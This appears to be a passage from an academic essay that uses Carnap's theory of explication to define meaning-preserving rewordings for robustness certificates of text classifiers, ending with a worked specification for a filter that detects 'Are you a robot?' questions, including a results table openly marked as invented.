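According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap's first step, clarifying the concept, includes identifying the context and purpose of the explication, and a concept needs explicating only if it is too inexact for that purpose. The purpose also determines how much similarity is enough. In a reply to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, which Österblom quotes, Carnap wrote that different situations justify different requirements. He said that strict synonymy might sometimes be necessary, but that logical equivalence is usually sufficient and may even be more than one needs. The readership matters because native speakers and people with limited English rated the same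 altered texts differently.

Context can change the meaning of a whole sentence, not just of a single word. Someone who types "Is this a robot?" to a bank's chatbot probably wants to know who is replying. In a toy shop's chat, the same question may be about a product. A definition that ignores the conversation must treat both messages alike.

The membership test makes the definition exact, and the ban on chains between texts with different correct labels keeps it consistent with those labels. The ban is equivalent to requiring that, for every text x, every member of S(x) have the same correct label as x. If every rewording keeps the label, so does every chain of rewordings, and a single rewording that changes the label is already a chain of one step. But a violation can be easier to spot in a longer chain. If a chain of substitutions turns a good plot into a terrible one and reverses the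 review's label, at least one substitution must be faulty, even if nobody can say which.

Often no step looks faulty, because the steps from "good" to "decent", "passable" and "mediocre" are all small. A definition can break the chain by using Carnap's zone of vagueness. If readers disagree about whether a review with a passable plot is positive, the definition leaves that review out of every set and gives it no set of its own. The sets for "decent" and "mediocre", which overlapped only at "passable", then share no text. This works only if the zone is wider than a single permitted change. Otherwise a rewording could jump across it. Contested reviews get no certificate, but readers don't agree on a label that a certificate could guarantee.

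Authors need an independent sample because a set will always contain the rewordings used to build it. Reporting how often the readers agree shows whether they applied a common standard. Österblom lists intersubjectivity as a quality of a good explicatum, and a set that reflects one annotator's judgement would lack it. The last requirement often conflicts with the one about context, because verifiers work best with simple shapes and accounting for context produces exceptions.

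### Four possible designs

One could choose substitutes for each word in its context, accept sentences that entail each other according to a language model, give a statistical guarantee over the output of a paraphrase generator, or restrict texts to a controlled language in which equivalence can be proved. The table compares these designs on four of the requirements. One would still have to supply the purpose and the measurements with any of them.

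| Requirement | Substitutes in context | Two-way entailment | Paraphrase generator | Controlled language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences in context | Partly: words still change one at a time | Yes for statements, but tone is ignored | Yes, if the generator sees the context | Only for sentences in the language |
| A test anyone can run | Yes, with a fixed model | Yes, with a fixed model and prompt | Not for a single text | Yes, if the language is small enough |
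| No chains between labels | Not ensured | Ensured by true entailment, not by a model's verdicts | Not ensured | Ensured if equivalent sentences share a label |
| Usable by a verifier | Yes | Not with current verifiers | Sampling replaces the proof | Yes, for short lists |

Choosing each word's substitutes in context is the smallest change from current practice. "Film" would have different substitutes in "a film of oil" and "a film about Paris". Interval bounds would still work because the lists of substitutes would be complete before verification began.

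*CluCERT* partly accounts for meaning by keeping only the largest cluster of altered texts, on the assumption that texts with the original meaning gather there while others scatter. This can fail if most of the available synonyms belong to the wrong sense of a word, as three quarters of the replacements made by the PWWS attack did. The clustering also affects only which texts are included in the vote, and the certificate still measures distance by the number of changed words. In the paper's example, replacing "thoughtful" with "polite" in a description of an airline's response to delays can mislead a model. Replacing it with "rude" also changes one word, so by the certificate's measure both versions are equally close to the original.

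Under two-way entailment, a model would compare whole sentences and confirm that each must be true whenever the other is. A great film is good, but a good film need not be great, so "great" fails as a rewording of "good". Rewordings with invented details also fail, because the original could be true while those details are false. But adding an empty clause about the weather passes, and so does replacing "film" with "flick". Questions are neither true nor false, so they would need a different test, such as whether the same facts settle the original question and its rewording.

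Entailment in both directions is transitive, but the verdicts of a model acting as judge may not be, especially if it accepts any pair above some level of confidence. Verification is the greater problem, because a verifier would have to prove that f(y) = f(x) for every text y that the judge accepts as a rewording of x, which would require analysing the judge as well as the classifier. The networks that Casadio and colleagues verified had 128 units, whereas Vicuna, a small language model by current standards, has 13 billion weights.

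Researchers can instead use a judge to filter a finite list of rewordings. *Guarding the Meaning* does this to test guard models, which estimate the probability that a chatbot's reply is safe. A language model rewords a reply under instructions to keep its meaning and tone, and a judge removes any version it doesn't confirm as meaning-preserving. The guard model is perfectly robust on that reply if its estimates for the original and all remaining versions fall on the same side of 0.5. Researchers can check every version on the list, but the result doesn't cover other rewordings.

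### Does a judge only move the vagueness?

Strictly speaking, a language model used as a judge removes the vagueness of "same meaning" if its weights, its prompt and the way it selects its output are fixed, because it then gives the same answer to the same pair of sentences every time. Whether those answers match readers' judgements remains open, but that is a question of similarity, not exactness.

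People had good reasons to trust thermometers over their own sense of warmth. The readings matched what people felt in most cases, thermometers that worked by different physical effects agreed with one another, and temperature appeared in many laws. A language model that judges whether a rewording preserves meaning may also match readers in most cases, but someone has to check. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between a mercury and a gas thermometer, because the models may have learned the same mistakes from the same texts. There are also no comparable laws about the models' judgments.

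The objection is therefore strong against a judge that nobody has compared with readers, but much weaker once the judge has passed such a comparison for the purpose at hand. The evidence has to come from outside the judge, because its own verdicts can't establish that it is a good one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar point by the philosopher Howard Stein, that whether an explicatum suits its purpose is a question for a language other than the explicatum's own.

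### Guarantees for a share of rewordings

A paraphrase generator can produce sentences of any length, and a statistical guarantee can replace a proof. *Lumos* (2025) certifies systems built on language models by estimating how often they behave as desired over a stated distribution of prompts. Applied to rewordings, the procedure would draw a fixed number of them independently, count how many leave the classifier's label unchanged, and compute a confidence interval by the Clopper-Pearson method, which uses exact binomial probabilities. If the classifier keeps its label on 990 of 1,000 rewordings, the 95% interval for the true share runs from 98.2% to 99.5%.

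The 95% means that the method produces an interval containing the true share in at least 95% of repeated samples. Reading it as the probability that this particular interval contains the true share is one of the common errors listed in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024).

Bad rewordings weaken such a guarantee less than one might expect. Let p be the share of the generator's output on which the classifier keeps its label, and v the share that readers accept as genuine rewordings. Even if every failure occurred on a genuine rewording, the failure rate among genuine rewordings would be at most

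(1 − p) / v.

With p = 0.98 and v = 0.75, that is 2.7%. No similar correction exists for wordings that the generator never produces. When Casadio and colleagues asked Vicuna to reword the medical query "Hair loss!", all five versions were in mock-archaic English, beginning with "Baldness is upon thee!" A clinic can learn little about its patients' queries from a guarantee over such output. An attacker could also succeed with just one of the failures that the percentage allows.

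*Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses a different statistical guarantee. Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of one, and the sets contain the right answer in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. A filter for robot questions could return "robot question", "other" or both, and disclose that it is a machine whenever the set includes "robot question". The guarantee holds if the new cases and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect their joint probability.

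In experiments on seven collections of questions, two of them medical, training on paraphrases and combining results across them made the method more stable under rewording. This stability is an experimental finding, whereas the guarantee depends on exchangeability, which fails if an attacker chooses the wording after seeing how the system behaves.

### Languages in which equivalence can be proved

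A controlled language is a fragment of English with a fixed vocabulary and grammar. If rules translate each of its sentences into a logical formula, two sentences count as rewordings of each other when their formulas are provably equivalent. Stipulations like Carnap's meaning postulates can make "film" and "movie" interchangeable. The fragment has to be limited, because no procedure can decide equivalence for all of first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some".

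Carnap considered a constructed language with explicit rules the most efficient method of explication, but, as Österblom reports, he thought it advisable for philosophical explications "only in special cases". Commands to a machine might be such a case, but film reviews are not, because people write them in ordinary English. Someone would first have to translate each review into the constructed language, which would raise the original question of whether the new wording kept the meaning.

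### From "warm" to a measure of meaning change

All four designs could also use a graded concept of rewording. Carnap distinguished classificatory concepts such as "warm", comparative ones such as "warmer", and quantitative ones such as temperature. He thought quantitative concepts were the most effective in science. For rewording, the classificatory concept is "keeps the meaning", the comparative one is "keeps more of the meaning than", and the quantitative one is a number m(x, x′) for how much the meaning changes between x and x′.

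Carnap's condition for temperature suggests how to test such a number. When one thing feels warmer than another, he required it to have the higher temperature in most cases. He did not require the reverse, so two things that feel equally warm may differ in temperature. Likewise, if readers say that y keeps more of x's meaning than z does, m(x, y) should in most cases be smaller than m(x, z). Researchers could test this by showing people x, y and z and asking whether y or z keeps more of x's meaning. The number of changed words fails the test because it does not depend on what the words mean.

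A certificate with radius r would then state that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with m(x, x′) ≤ r.

Suppose that in "The film was surprisingly good", changing "surprisingly" to "strangely" adds a distance of 0.7 from the original, and changing "good" to "decent" adds 0.6. The simple word-scoring classifier that could not get a certificate for all 36 versions fails only on those with both changes, which are at least 1.3 from the original. On these texts it could get a certificate for any radius below 1.3, whereas it got none with the yes-or-no set. A larger radius is not always better, because if changing "good" to "bad" adds 3, a certificate with radius 3 would guarantee that the classifier wrongly gives both sentences the same label.

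A graded measure also deals better with chains. Assume that m is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, so that going from x to z by way of y is never shorter than going directly:

m(x, z) ≤ m(x, y) + m(y, z).

A certificate with radius r for x then gives any y inside it a certificate with radius r − m(x, y). If the original sentence has a radius of 1.2, the version with "decent" has a radius of at least 0.6. Because the guaranteed radius shrinks with each step, a chain of rewordings cannot extend the guarantee from "good" to "terrible".

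Changes of meaning, unlike changes of temperature, vary in kind. "Strangely good" adds oddness, while "surprisingly decent" weakens the praise, and readers may be unable to say which changes the meaning more. To measure both changes with a single number, we would need a convention for comparing them.

Treating the size of the numbers as meaningful is also a problem. Österblom compares Carnap's three kinds of concept with the scales of measurement that the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens published in 1946. On an ordinal scale, such as the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, only the order matters. A harder mineral scratches a softer one, but the steps between grades need not be equal. Readers' ratings of meaning from 1 to 4 are probably ordinal too, so there is no basis for adding 0.7 and 0.6.

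An ordinal certificate could use a reference sentence instead of a number, guaranteeing that the classifier keeps its label for every text that readers rank closer to the original than "The film was surprisingly decent". This is less precise, but people can understand it without knowing how m is calculated. A verifier would still need a computable measure that reproduces the readers' ranking. To be fruitful in Carnap's sense, the measure would also have to appear in laws, such as one stating that the chance of a classifier changing its label rises with m in the same way for different classifiers.

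### Do rival definitions converge?

Bordt and colleagues describe what they call the convergence argument, which supports an exact definition of an informal concept by proving that several attempts to define the concept are equivalent. Their example is computability. Turing's machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, the lambda calculus rewrites expressions by fixed rules, and the general recursive functions come from systems of equations, yet all three define the same functions. If all three failed to capture the informal concept, they would have to fail in exactly the same way, which is unlikely given their different starting points.

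Bordt and colleagues also give an example of divergence. Various methods for calculating which features of an input were important for a neural network's prediction give very different answers, so they cannot all be exact versions of the same concept.

Definitions of rewording also differ in which sentences they include. The word lists allow the substitution that gives "The film was surprisingly great", but that sentence fails the test of two-way entailment. The version with the empty clause about the weather passes that test, although it can't be produced from the word lists.

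Researchers could still measure how often the definitions agree on a common sample. Agreement would support them only to the extent that they were independent. Ladha and colleagues encounter this problem in defining feasible computation, where two proposals that might have supported the standard definition turn out to assume it. Language models trained on much the same texts may also agree without providing independent support.

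Bordt and colleagues describe another strategy, the argument by derivation, which lists properties that any acceptable definition must have and proves that only one definition has them all. The obvious properties do not single out one definition of rewording. Suppose every text must be a rewording of itself, and the relation must be symmetric and transitive and must preserve the correct label. The relation that holds only between a text and itself meets all these conditions, as does having the same correct label, and so do many relations between these extremes.

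If neither argument works, it may be better to accept several definitions for different purposes, as is done for feasible computation. On the standard definition, a problem is feasible if some procedure solves it within a polynomial number of steps, such as n² or n³, where n is the length of the input. Another definition lets the procedure flip coins and make errors with limited probability. Ladha and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that it is not known whether the two definitions cover the same problems. Specialists in property testing, which studies very fast checks, count even reading the whole input as infeasible.

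A concept can have several definitions, but each must still meet certain requirements. Ladha and colleagues require that everything feasible be computable and that some computable things not be feasible. A definition of rewording for film reviews must likewise ensure that every rewording has the same correct label as the original, and that some reviews with that label are not rewordings.

The standard definition of feasibility also has a stability that perturbation sets lack. The same problems remain feasible when one ordinary model of a computer is replaced with another, whereas replacing an embedding changes the perturbation set. Running one feasible procedure after another is still feasible, but a rewording of a rewording may fall outside the set. Different purposes can justify separate definitions for content, intent and typing errors, but they don't explain why a word's list of substitutes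 should have eight neighbours rather than nine.

People who use several definitions also have to distinguish between them, as Carnap's work on confirmation illustrates. Evidence can "confirm" a hypothesis by making it probable, or by making it more probable than before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that combining principles that hold for different senses led to the absurd result that every statement confirms every other. We get the chain from "good" to "mediocre" in a similar way, by treating closeness in content as sameness.

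### A specification for "Are you a robot?"

Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a filter that recognises this question a definite purpose. A business that uses generative AI to deal with someone in a consumer transaction must disclose this if the person asks, but only if the question is "a clear and unambiguous request" to learn whether a person or a machine is replying. The administrative fine can reach $2,500 per violation. A business avoids enforcement if its AI clearly discloses what it is at the start and throughout the interaction, so the specification is for a business whose AI does not. The relevant readers are ordinary customers who use English in a text chat. Missing a request is worse than disclosing unnecessarily.

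Two messages make the same request if readers who can see the conversation so far take both as clear requests to find out whether a human or a machine is replying. The definition depends on intent, so "Am I speaking with a person?" qualifies, and so does the negated question. Unlike the positive label for film reviews, the positive label here stands for a single request, so all texts with that label are rewordings of one another.

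*The R-U-A-Robot Dataset* (Gros, Li and Yu, 2021), whose questions Casadio and colleagues later used, makes a similar distinction. It pairs over 2,500 phrasings of "Are you a robot?" with over 2,500 near misses, for which merely confirming that the system is not human would be an insufficient or awkward reply.

**Test.** Nobody can list every such request, but a small controlled grammar can define some of them exactly:

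- an optional opening: "Hi,", "Sorry,", "Wait," or "Just checking:"
- a beginning: "Are you", "Aren't you", "Am I talking to" or "Am I chatting with"
- an ending: "a robot", "a chatbot", "a machine", "an AI", "a bot", "a human", "a real person" or "a person"

This gives 5 × 4 × 8 = 160 questions, counting the absence of an opening as a choice. The grammar leaves out "Is this a robot?" because of the toy shop. The set also allows one missing letter per question, but never the first or last letter of a word. That makes 1,804 different texts, few enough to run the classifier on all of them. Readers should check the misspelt texts too, since a missing letter can produce a different word, as in "Are you a root?"

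Five readers vote on each message outside the list. A message counts as a clear request if at least four accept it, as something else if at least four reject it, and as contested otherwise.

The sample includes messages from 600 people who had no part in building the filter, each trying to find out whether their chat partner is human. Taking only one message from each person helps keep the sample independent. Another 600 messages resemble this question but don't ask it, such as "Are you a chump?" In experiments by Casadio and colleagues, the altered version "You a chump" fell inside a region meant for questions about whether the chat partner is a robot.

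**Reported figures.** The results in this table are invented to show what a report would contain.

| Figure | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Listed texts that the classifier flags | 1,804 of 1,804 |
| Listed texts that a second group of readers rejects (over-inclusion) | 4 of 1,804 |
| Readers' votes on the 600 attempts | 540 clear, 40 contested, 20 rejected |
| Clear requests missing from the list (under-inclusion) | 486 of 540 |
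| Clear requests that the classifier flags | 535 of 540 (95% interval: 97.9% to 99.7%) |
| Near misses that the classifier flags | 30 of 600 |
| Agreement among readers (Fleiss's kappa) | 0.70 |

Casadio and colleagues published comparable figures. With filtered rewordings, the network they trained recognised 98.9% of the robot questions in the test data and 94.1% of the altered ones. Of the sentences it flagged, 85% in the test data and 83% in the altered set were robot questions. But their two annotators agreed poorly on the labels, and the team was unsure whether a question such as "what is your favorite food" should lead to disclosure. A legal standard would have given the annotators a common rule to apply. The specification reports counts because technical names for percentages are easy to confuse. A footnote in Casadio and colleagues' paper swaps the formulas for precision (the share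 of flagged texts that are correct) and recall (the share of correct texts that are flagged).

With the invented results, the certificate would establish that this version of the classifier flags all 1,804 listed texts. It would also include an estimate that the classifier flags between 97.9% and 99.7% of clear requests from people like those in the sample. Most of those requests are not on the list, so only the estimate applies to them.

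The certificate would not cover a customer who searches for a wording that the filter misses, because that person does not write like a random member of the sample. It would also lapse when the business retrained the classifier. It would not show that the business complies with the law, because a court could disagree with the readers about which requests are clear, and a chatbot could still give a false answer to a question that the filter had recognised.
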